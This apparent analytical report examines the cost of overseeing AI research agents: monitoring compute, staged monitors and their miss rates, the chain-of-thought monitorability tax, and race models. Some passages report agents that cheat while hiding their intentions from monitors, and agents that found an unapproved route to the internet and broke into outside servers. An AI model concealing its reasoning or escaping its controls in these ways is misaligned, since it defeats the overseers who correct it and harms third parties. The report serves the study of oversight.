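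The comparison also had an unusual starting point. The July shutdown had already disrupted reinforcement learning by early August, so the 2% excludes that earlier and possibly much larger loss. Most of the Astra compute before 7 August went to testing safety measures, so some of the later fall may have come from those tests ending rather than from the new restrictions.

OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest since it began counting in January 2025. But the company's available compute had grown a lot since 2025 and researchers were using agents more, so the number might have been even higher without the restrictions. OpenAI says that the pace of research probably won't rise as fast as figures like this one.

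To measure how much the restrictions slowed research, an analyst would have to estimate how the research would have gone without them. No similar lab or team carried on under the old rules, and OpenAI had no earlier case to compare. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development in response to safety concerns.

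A different lab could have lost much more or much less. OpenAI could move its chips to other work because about three quarters of the work in the data involved models that the August restrictions did not cover. A lab that restricted all its models at once could not have done this. But OpenAI was rebuilding its research environments during an emergency. A lab that built the same protections into its systems from the start might avoid much of the disruption, though not the daily slowdown that some restrictions cause.

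### What happens when people review less

The simplest way to save time is to review less closely. Open-source AI projects, whose code and review comments are public, show signs of this. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations and compared the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They counted human reviewers' comments on particular lines of code, and separated out accounts that merged very large numbers of changes.

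In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, they left 1.82 on changes with no detected AI use (46% of the earlier rate) and 1.44 on changes with detected use (36%). The share of changes with no detected AI use that received at least one human review stayed close to 80%, so a lab that tracked only whether someone had reviewed each change could have missed the decline.

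The decline in comments is smaller per change than per line, because changes got longer. In the study's monthly figures, reviewed changes without detected AI use received about 1.45 comments each in March 2024 and 1.10 in June 2026, a fall of about a quarter. Across changes with and without detected AI use, reviewers wrote nearly twice as many comments in June 2026 as in March 2024, but on more than four times as many lines. Some of that growth comes from new repositories, but Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline per line in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

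Fewer comments per line suggest that people are paying less attention, but automated checks may instead have caught the minor problems before a person looked, or AI-written code may have been longer without being harder to understand. The study does not distinguish between these explanations, and it does not show that anyone reviewed less to save time. Its methods also miss many uses of AI, so the "non-AI" group probably includes some AI-written code. Frontier labs keep most of their code private and may review it differently.

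Relying on AI can also leave people less able to review its work later. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for handling several tasks at once. Only half had access to an AI assistant, which could write the full solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and then took a quiz without AI on the concepts involved.

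The group with AI averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster. The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a reviewer needs to work out why an agent's code is wrong. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably helped them learn.

The experiment tested how well people learned an unfamiliar library in a single session, not how well experts oversee research. The assistant also worked through a chat window, so people had to think about what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of understanding with agents, which need less input. InfoQ reports that agents write most of the Claude Code team's code and that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. That may be normal for a large codebase, but it makes the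 team more dependent on its automated checks.

Results seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, three of which went with quiz scores of 65% or more. Four participants had the AI write everything and finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39%. Another four repeatedly asked the AI to find and fix their errors. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Two participants had the AI generate the code and then asked questions until they understood it. They scored 86% and averaged 24 minutes, about a quarter longer than the four who simply accepted the AI's code. These groups are tiny, though, and participants chose their own approach, so the more careful ones may have scored higher anyway.

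## What does oversight cost in money and compute, and who pays?

OpenAI estimates that its research monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors, which is the clearest published figure for the cost of oversight at a frontier lab. There seem to be no public figures for reviewers' pay, assessors' fees or the revenue that labs lose when they delay a release. Company accounts do give an idea of what compute is worth to a lab, and so of what the lab gives up by using some for oversight.

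### What a lab pays for

The 20% figure for **monitor compute** applies only to the inference being monitored, not to everything a lab runs. Suppose agents account for 40% of a lab's research compute and the rest goes to jobs that need no monitor. Monitoring would then add 8% to the research compute bill (0.4 × 0.2). OpenAI cautions that the cost varies substantially between training and evaluation jobs.

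Anthropic's registration statement, which the company filed in October 2026 before offering its shares to the public, shows how much compute can be worth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives these figures, the last two of which are its own estimates:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
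| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for every dollar it spent serving paying customers (16.29 / 2.38), and customers wanted more compute than it could supply. Each dollar of compute taken from paying customers to run a monitor could therefore cost the company several dollars in sales. The loss would probably be smaller than the average suggests, since the next sale is usually worth less than the typical one. If the compute came from research instead, the company would lose research progress.

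Anthropic's accounts don't show what it spends on oversight. Their three main categories are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. The cost of monitoring research agents presumably falls mostly under research and development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes the company as assessing its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so Anthropic may not routinely calculate a separate figure for monitoring even internally.

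**Staff time** goes into reviewing work and responding to alerts. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that Anthropic screens every action agents take on its main internal platform before they carry it out. In August 2026 it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A block need not involve a person, but if someone spent a hypothetical five minutes on each, the work would occupy about 11 full-time staff. Having people spend one second on every action would take more than 1,700 staff, which is why a lab would leave the first check to software.

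False alarms add to this cost. OpenAI's highest-priority alerts go to its safety, security and research teams at once, so a false alarm that takes the full 30 minutes to dismiss occupies people on all three teams. The lab also has to keep people available to respond, even when there are few alerts.

**Engineering** is partly a one-off expense. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI isolated its research jobs more strongly, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced accounts' standing access to its systems. It also began using its models to test the new barriers continuously, which will keep taking compute after they are built. OpenAI described the cost as great but gave no dollar figure.

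**External assessors** need pay, access and time from the lab's staff. Several labs have given METR access and tokens (the units labs use to measure model usage), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. These labs therefore bear part of the cost in kind, and METR's donors presumably bear another part.

Giving assessors access also exposes a lab's secrets. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This reduced the commercial risk of the assessment but also gave outsiders less reason to trust the result.

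**Delayed releases** may cost more than all the reviewers and assessors combined. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

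A lab can't observe what it would have sold without a delay, but the loss can be roughly estimated. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year, or $3.8 billion a month. If a new model would have raised revenue by 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, delaying it by a month would cost about $190 million in sales. The loss might be smaller at a lab that already sells all the compute it can spare, because customers would keep buying the older model. It could be much larger if customers left for a rival's better model in the meantime and didn't come back.

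### Staged monitoring

A model that investigates a long transcript can use more compute than the agent that produced it, so running the best available monitor on everything would be very expensive. Labs can avoid most of this cost by monitoring in stages. A check that uses little compute runs on all activity, a second that uses more runs only on what the first flags, and the one that uses the most runs only on what still looks suspicious. OpenAI's layered system works this way, and the detectors that use the least compute run on every token a model generates.

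Let *c1*, *c2* and *c3* be the costs of the three checks, each as a share of the agent's own compute on the activity that the check examines. Let *f1* be the share of all activity that the first check passes on, and *f2* the share of this that the second check passes on. The overhead is:

overhead = c1 + f1·c2 + f1·f2·c3

As an invented example, suppose the checks cost 1%, 20% and 300% of the agent's own compute, the first check escalates 5% of activity and the second escalates 2% of what it receives:

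0.01 + (0.05 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0.02 × 3) = 0.023

Oversight adds 2.3% to the agent's compute use. The most compute-intensive check uses three times as much compute as the agent on the activity it examines, but it adds only 0.3 percentage points because it examines one thousandth of all activity. Running it on everything would quadruple compute use.

The saving depends on how selective the first check is. If it escalated 25% of activity instead of 5%, the overhead would rise to 7.5%, even if each check cost the same. But a highly selective check may miss more harmful episodes, and those never reach the better monitors. If each of the three checks detects 90% of the harmful episodes that reach it, the whole system detects only 73% (0.9³). Lowering the first check's threshold would catch more of these episodes but also send more harmless activity to the expensive stages.

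It also costs money to find out what the first check misses. If the lab in the example gave a second-stage review to a random 5% of unflagged activity, as OpenAI does, the review would use about 0.95% of the agent's compute (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.20), nearly as much as the same review of everything the first check flagged. Most of the sample would be harmless, but without it the lab would know much less about how many problems the first check was missing.

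If an agent's activity skipped the first check, as it does in OpenAI's frontier training, the overhead in the example would be 26% (0.20 + 0.02 × 3) instead of 2.3%. This may help explain why OpenAI's real figure is so much higher than the example's.

### Spending most on the riskiest actions

If a lab applies expensive safety measures to only a small share of what its agents do, the common objection that it will lose to competitors that don't pay for them is weaker. If an extra check costs 50 times as much as the action it examines, but only one action in 500 needs it, the check adds 10% to the total cost (50 / 500). For 50 times the cost of the action, the lab could have several independent models examine it, or give the task to a slower model that it has tested more thoroughly.

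Labs already concentrate their oversight to some extent on more capable models or riskier changes. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, including use outside training and evaluation, after deciding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Code team chooses what to oversee based on the estimated risk of each change rather than on the model.

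The weakness of this approach is that it depends on identifying the riskiest actions first. If a classifier does this, the expensive check will miss any harmful action the classifier fails to flag, just as a staged monitor misses whatever its first stage fails to flag. A harmful action may also look routine. The impossible tasks that OpenAI unintentionally set in May, for example, were part of ordinary training. A check reserved for obviously dangerous actions, such as changing a security setting, would probably not have covered the design of those tasks.

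A lab can instead arrange the work so that dangerous actions are possible only in a few places, for example by giving the password for a sensitive system to a single well-monitored agent and making all the others send it requests. Nobody then has to judge the risk of each action separately, but the arrangement works only if agents can't get around it. In July, OpenAI's agents found their own route to the internet, so a costly check on approved connections would have missed them. Labs that concentrate their oversight still need some cheap monitoring everywhere else.

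### The monitorability tax

Much of this monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI built 13 tests of this ability and found that monitors usually did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and final outputs. Extra compute also improved a monitor's predictions more when it could read the reasoning. A lab that keeps its models' reasoning readable can therefore get better monitoring for the same money.

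Keeping the reasoning readable also has a cost, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. To study it, OpenAI trained models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100. It trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort to compare how easy the models were to monitor when they performed equally well.

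A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. The smaller model needed more inference compute to reach the same performance, and a lab that spent that same total on the larger model would get slightly better performance but much less readable reasoning.

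OpenAI trained each model in the experiment only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend well. The performance tests covered the same kinds of task as the training, so the cost might differ on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also didn't count the time a user waits for an answer, which could matter a lot to a researcher whose agent has to write a much longer chain of thought.

An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, applies the same term to training. When the researchers rewarded agents partly for reasoning that a monitor approved of, a small amount of this training made the agents both more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agents learned to hide their intentions while still cheating at a significant rate. The tax is the early benefits that a lab gives up by avoiding this kind of training, as OpenAI now does.

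Some ways of making models easier to monitor cost little because a lab can use them selectively. In preliminary tests, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had made real use of a hint. Reading the models' reasoning about these questions generally improved monitoring, especially when their original reasoning was short. A lab could ask such questions only when an earlier check raised a concern.

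It is less clear whether the tax is rising. In late 2025, OpenAI found that monitorability changed little over two of its large reinforcement learning runs, though it warned that much larger runs might change it more. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper on that work, also warns that readable reasoning may not survive changes in training methods or data. In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

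This decline suggests that keeping reasoning readable now takes more extra compute for OpenAI's strongest models, but it doesn't show how much more. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat its earlier comparison and measure how much extra compute a more readable model needs to match Astra. There may also be no smaller model that can match Astra at any level of effort, in which case a lab couldn't recover the lost readability with compute alone. OpenAI has released data and code for its monitorability tests and added results for several older models, which should make such trends easier to follow.

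### Safety research is a separate expense

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels, and one week may not be typical. For instance, a large training run that week would have lowered the safety share even if the safety teams had used as much compute as usual.

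The labels also involve judgement. Soni reports that Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability research, and therefore called its estimate conservative. A study of why models misread instructions, for example, could make them both safer and more useful. Another lab could count the same work as safety research and report a higher figure.

We can't tell from this 6% what Anthropic spends on oversight. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says the compute goes to "safety monitoring", but Soni and Gan both say it goes to safety work or research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the oversight of agents and the allocation of compute as separate measurements. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* lists the proposed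 oversight measures as how much agent activity the company monitors, how long review takes and how often agents' behaviour is flagged, none of which is an amount of compute.

Spending on a safety experiment, such as a test of a new way to make models honest, produces knowledge that a lab can use again. The monitoring budget pays for checks on work already under way, most of which may be capability research.

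Combining compute for safety research and compute for monitoring into one figure can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab uses 100 units of compute for research, including 6 for safety experiments, and another 8 for monitors. If it counts the monitors as safety work, its safety share rises from 6% to 13% (14 / 108), although its research has not changed. To compare labs, an analyst would need both figures and each lab's rule for dividing mixed work.

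### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

If a lab can't obtain more chips, any extra compute for safety research has to be taken from serving customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice for a single lab whose regulator wants to make a catastrophe less likely. The model covers safety research but not monitoring. Its risk figures come from assumptions in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

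At Gan's "full speed", the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The lab takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and its compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, during this period. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk. Half of this learning happens without dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute.

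The regulator sets a service budget, which limits how much customers can lose. In the main case, they can lose 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes that this value grows with the square root of the compute customers get, so their smallest affordable share *i* satisfies:

1 − √(i / 0.45) = 0.115, so i = 0.45 × 0.885² ≈ 0.352

Customers therefore keep about 35.2% of the compute, and safety research rises from 5% to 14.8%. Because of diminishing returns, nearly tripling safety compute speeds up learning by only about 36% (½ + ½√(14.8 / 5) ≈ 1.36). If the lab keeps these shares constant, the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. Capability research still gets 50% of the compute throughout, so the lab reaches every milestone on the original date.

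The lab can reduce risk further with the same service budget by putting more compute into safety research at the start. Customers lose less from an early cut, because the lab has less compute and its models are weaker, and early safety knowledge reduces risk for longer. A simple schedule gives safety research 25.8% of the compute for the first 30% of capability progress and 5% after that, which reduces the risk of catastrophe to 52.1%. A more flexible schedule, which starts with over a third of the compute in safety, reduces it to 51%. Both results are based on Gan's assumption of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25% instead, the flexible schedule reduces it to 14%.

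Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the 18-month period by about 0.11 months, or a little over three days. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to the risks of existing models for longer. In the main case the benefit outweighs the added exposure, so a point taken from capability research reduces risk 25% more than a point taken from customers.

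But the delay also makes customers wait for better models, and perhaps for more compute. Once the lab reaches the end of the period, it no longer needs its capability research compute. If all of that compute can go to customers, their share rises to 95%, and putting this off is costly. If none of it can, perhaps because the chips are badly suited to serving customers, their share stays at 45% and they lose much less from a delay. Gan compares the two sources when customers already have 35.2%. The table shows what moving one more percentage point into safety research would do, with risk measured as cumulative hazard (*H* in the formula *P* = 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where *P* is the probability of catastrophe) and services in the units of Gan's index:

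| Source of the compute | Fall in hazard | Services lost | Fall in hazard per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute from customers loses less value than taking it from capability research if customers can use all the freed compute later, and more if they can use none of it. The two losses are equal when customers' share of compute after the period would be 63.5%, because delaying the research would then postpone a gain of about 34% in the value of their services (0.352 × 1.34² ≈ 0.635, allowing for rounding).

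Several assumptions can move this threshold far enough to reverse the answer. With a larger service budget, each further cut hurts customers more, so above a budget of about 30%, taking compute from capability research does less harm even if customers can later use all the freed compute. The same is true if extra compute does little to speed up capability research, because losing compute then delays it less. Gan's square-root assumption about customers matters even more. If the value of extra compute to them falls off faster than the square root implies, the threshold can exceed 100%, in which case capability research should give up the compute whatever happens after the period.

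The answer also depends on capability research's initial share of compute. Gan finds that when this share is above 64%, capability research is the cheaper source of extra safety compute, however much compute customers can use later. (This figure is close to the 63.5% threshold only by coincidence, as that threshold concerns customers' share after the period.) In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, on these accounts, extra safety compute should come from capability research, but acknowledges that the 73% includes free users and internal use.

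With those items removed, the conclusion is much less certain. Tom's Hardware's estimate for free users implies that training, research and internal use took 66% to 73% of compute spending. If 6% of that was safety research, as in the sample week, 62% to 69% of the total was left for capability research and internal use. The 64% point lies inside this range, and removing internal use would lower the range. The answer may also differ between labs and from year to year. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024, but about half in 2025.

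At the 11.5% budget, the timing of safety research matters more than the source of its compute. Starting with more safety research reduces the modelled risk by 6.7 percentage points compared with keeping the shares constant. Also allowing cuts to capability research reduces it by at most another 0.9 points, even when customers can't use any of the freed compute.

The model contains no prices, so "customers pay" means only that they get less service. Gan doesn't say who would bear the cost in money. Anthropic might absorb the lost sales, for example, or raise its prices. Gan's argument for spending early also wouldn't apply directly to monitoring. Safety knowledge can keep reducing risk after the experiments end, but a monitor protects only the work it checks, so its cost keeps growing as agents do more.

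## Why do organisations want different amounts of oversight?

An organisation deciding how much oversight to have weighs the time and money that oversight takes against the harm it might prevent. Organisations can disagree about how much time and money it takes, how likely the harm is, or how much the harm would matter. A simple model helps to separate these reasons.

### A small model of the choice

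This model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. An actor, such as a lab or a government, chooses an amount of oversight *o* between 0 (none) and 1 (the most that is practical). Without oversight, the chance of serious harm is *p*, and the actor counts the harm as a loss of *L*. Oversight reduces the chance to *p*·e^(−*ko*), where *k* measures how effective it is. Full oversight costs *c*, and partial oversight costs proportionally less. The actor minimises the expected loss plus the cost:

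p·e^(−ko)·L + c·o

More oversight is worth having as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. At the best choice the two are equal:

k·p·L·e^(−ko) = c, so o* = (1/k)·ln(kpL/c)

If *kpL* is no greater than *c*, even the first bit of oversight costs more than it saves, so the actor chooses none. If the formula gives more than 1, the actor chooses full oversight.

With *p* = 0.02, *k* = 3, *c* = 2 and *L* = 100, the best amount of oversight is ln(3)/3 ≈ 0.37. This reduces the expected loss from 2 to 0.67 and costs 0.73, for a total of 1.40. Full oversight would bring the total to 2.10, slightly more than the total of 2 with no oversight.

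An actor that counts three times the loss chooses ln(9)/3 ≈ 0.73. An actor that counts the original loss but thinks harm is three times as likely chooses the same amount, because *p* and *L* enter the formula only as a product. An actor that pays a third of the price for oversight also chooses this amount.

| Actor | *p* | *L* | *c* | Oversight chosen | Risk it thinks remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
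| Original | 2% | 100 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.67% |
| Counts three times the loss | 2% | 300 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.22% |
| Thinks harm three times as likely | 6% | 100 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.67% |
| Pays a third of the price | 2% | 100 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.22% |

Someone who knows only that an organisation chose 0.73 can't tell whether it has unusual values, unusual beliefs or cheap oversight. The difference matters when new evidence arrives. If a good study convinced everyone that *p* was 2%, the actor that had believed 6% would reduce its oversight to 0.37, but the actor that counts a loss of 300 would stay at 0.73.

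Asking each actor how much risk it thinks remains would help show why they differ. The actor with the higher estimate of *p* would answer 0.67%, while the one that counts a larger loss would answer 0.22%. The answers would not show why that actor counts a larger loss, because *L* depends on both how much damage it believes the harm would do and whose losses it thinks matter.

### Harm that falls on other people

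A company usually bears only part of the damage it causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure in which many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to reduce them. The July break-in is an example from research, since the agents were OpenAI's and the servers belonged to Hugging Face.

In the model, a lab that would bear 100 of a total loss of 300 chooses an oversight level of 0.37, while a government that counts the whole loss wants 0.73, even if the two agree on every fact. The gap widens for very large harms because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Past that point, a worse catastrophe doesn't increase its shareholders' loss, though its staff and leaders may still care about it.

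Fines and liability rules can make a lab count more of the loss, but they don't change how likely it thinks harm is. If a fine makes a lab count the full 300 but the lab thinks harm is only a third as likely as the government thinks it is, it chooses 0.37 again. Gan cites research on a similar problem by Guerreiro and colleagues, which found that taxes fall short when developers hold different beliefs about risk.

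### Beliefs about risk and about oversight

Labs and outsiders have little data on *p*, because the harms that worry them most have not happened. They can also disagree about *k*, and either a lower or a higher estimate can lead an actor to choose less oversight. The original actor would choose 0.27 if it thought oversight half as effective (*k* = 1.5) and 0.30 if it thought oversight twice as effective (*k* = 6). Both are below 0.37, because the sceptic thinks more oversight would achieve too little and the optimist thinks a small amount is enough. A lab with little oversight might therefore be either pessimistic about its monitors or very confident in them.

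Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk. Gan considers a regulator that wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe at roughly 1% without delaying any AI milestone by more than a year. In the paper's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research. Learning enough would take at least 17.2 months with all compute going to safety, and the lab has 30 months in total.

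It is therefore impossible to keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 / 30). Someone who thinks it is half as productive would have to give up the cap or the deadline, while someone slightly more optimistic might hope to keep both. Choices about oversight also depend to some extent on uncertain estimates, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the company's monitors miss.

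### Shortages of money and compute

The cost *c* is whatever the actor gives up, so it depends on how short of money and chips the actor is. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", so running a monitor there uses chips that could otherwise serve customers or run experiments.

If oversight cost twice as much, the original actor would reduce its oversight from 0.37 to 0.14. At three times the cost, it would choose none. A start-up with little money might therefore do far less oversight than a rich lab whose leaders care about safety just as much. A smaller company may also have less of its own to lose, which would lower *L*.

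### What outsiders can't see

People outside a lab may want more oversight than the people inside because they know less about the lab's risk. For example, suppose outsiders know that half of all labs are careful, with *p* = 2%, and half are careless, with *p* = 10%, but can't tell which are which. To them, the chance of harm at any given lab is 6%. If they put the loss from harm at 100, they want an oversight level of 0.73 at every lab. A careful lab that assumes the same loss knows its own risk is 2% and wants a level of only 0.37.

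Assurance could reduce the disagreement by helping outsiders tell careful labs from careless ones. If they could, they would want an oversight level of 0.37 from the careful labs and 0.90 from the careless ones, an average of about 0.63. Good evidence would let the industry do less oversight overall and put it where it is most useful. Careless labs have a reason to withhold this evidence, and even careful labs, which have a reason to provide it, may refuse if an assessment would expose their commercial secrets.

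### A race between labs

Rivalry can make oversight more costly, because a lab that slows down may lose its lead. Suppose two thirds of the original actor's cost of 2 comes from the fear of falling behind. If every lab had to adopt the same oversight, that part would disappear, *c* would fall to 0.67 and the actor would choose an oversight level of 0.73. It may therefore want a rule for everyone that requires twice as much oversight as it would choose alone, and this need not be hypocritical.

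*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions reduces a team's chance of being first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

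A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team's payoff is 1 − *E*, where *E* is enmity. At *E* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *E* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Consider first teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one of them reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *sE*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now *ε* less likely to work. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

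sE/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(En), or full safety if µ is at least En

Teams are less careful when they have more rivals, because a team that probably won't win has little to lose from making its own AI more dangerous but still gains the same advantage by cutting safety.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *x*/(*En* − *E* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by *E*, again up to 1. It can afford to be careful if it is far ahead, but takes almost no precautions if the race is close. With *E* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

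| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information can make a race more dangerous. Two teams that don't know how far apart they are both choose full safety, because a small cut in safety probably wouldn't change who wins. Once they know that they are almost level, each has a reason to make a small cut, because it would decide the race.

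Knowing other teams' capabilities can lower the risk. With two teams, *E* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability but 42% if they know everyone's. Having more teams can also lower the risk. With *E* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, if teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

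These results depend heavily on the assumptions that safety always slows a team down, that only the winner's precautions matter, that teams choose once and can't respond to each other, and that no customer or government rewards or punishes them. Enmity also matters, since the risk is lower when teams mind a rival's success less. When applying the model to labs, the value of *µ* might be the first assumption to examine. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk is lower in every version of the model if skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high *µ*).

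*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that those who are behind take more risks, using results from a two-player race game. But the players didn't have a lab's reputation, staff or legal duties to consider.

A race can also continue when nobody expects to benefit from it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It finds that above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, and that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. In such a market, we could infer very little from a lab's behaviour about how much risk it wants to take.

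### How shared danger and common rules change the race

Rivals have more reason to be careful if a disaster would ruin all of them and they can respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety improves at a steady rate, and if the leading firm's AI gets too far ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader slows down out of self-interest alone and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can persist, so two industries with the same risks and values could end up with very different amounts of caution.

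Information has a different effect here than in the older race model. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, slowing down is harder to sustain, because a firm that speeds up again can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Teams in the older model couldn't respond at all, so knowing that a race was close only gave them a reason to cut safety. When labs can react to each other, assurance at one lab may therefore be worth more to its competitors than the older model suggests.

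*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common rule could achieve, using a model in which three labs compete for a commercial prize and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three have at stake. As in Gan's model of safety compute, racing labs take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Under a rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 4.1%.

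Each lab goes faster than the common rule would allow, partly because it ignores the danger to the other two and partly because it wants the prize. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the prize, averaging over the order in which the two causes are removed. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead. The 18 months is an assumption, and Gan set the strength of the contest to produce it, so the model shows how large the incentive to race would have to be under that assumption and doesn't measure the actual incentive.

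Rules that require more safety work without limiting speed achieve much less in this model. If every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. A single lab slowing down alone also achieves much less than a common rule, since its rivals slow only part of the way. But labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs would probably publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

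### When safety helps a competitor

Investing in safety can give a company an advantage over its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several firms that build products on one provider's AI model, such as travel agencies with customer service chatbots. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice costs the agency money, so an agency that makes its chatbot safer has lower costs than its rivals and takes some of their business. Competition therefore generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

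The provider of an AI model may invest too little in safety because its safety work benefits every firm that uses the model, while the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Fines, subsidies and minimum standards can raise this investment, though a very strict standard might drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's results concern everyday errors rather than catastrophes. They may apply to research oversight that makes the finished product more reliable, such as when a reviewer finds a flaw in the training data. They apply much less to the risk that an agent escapes during an internal test, since customers may never learn how closely the lab was watching the agent.

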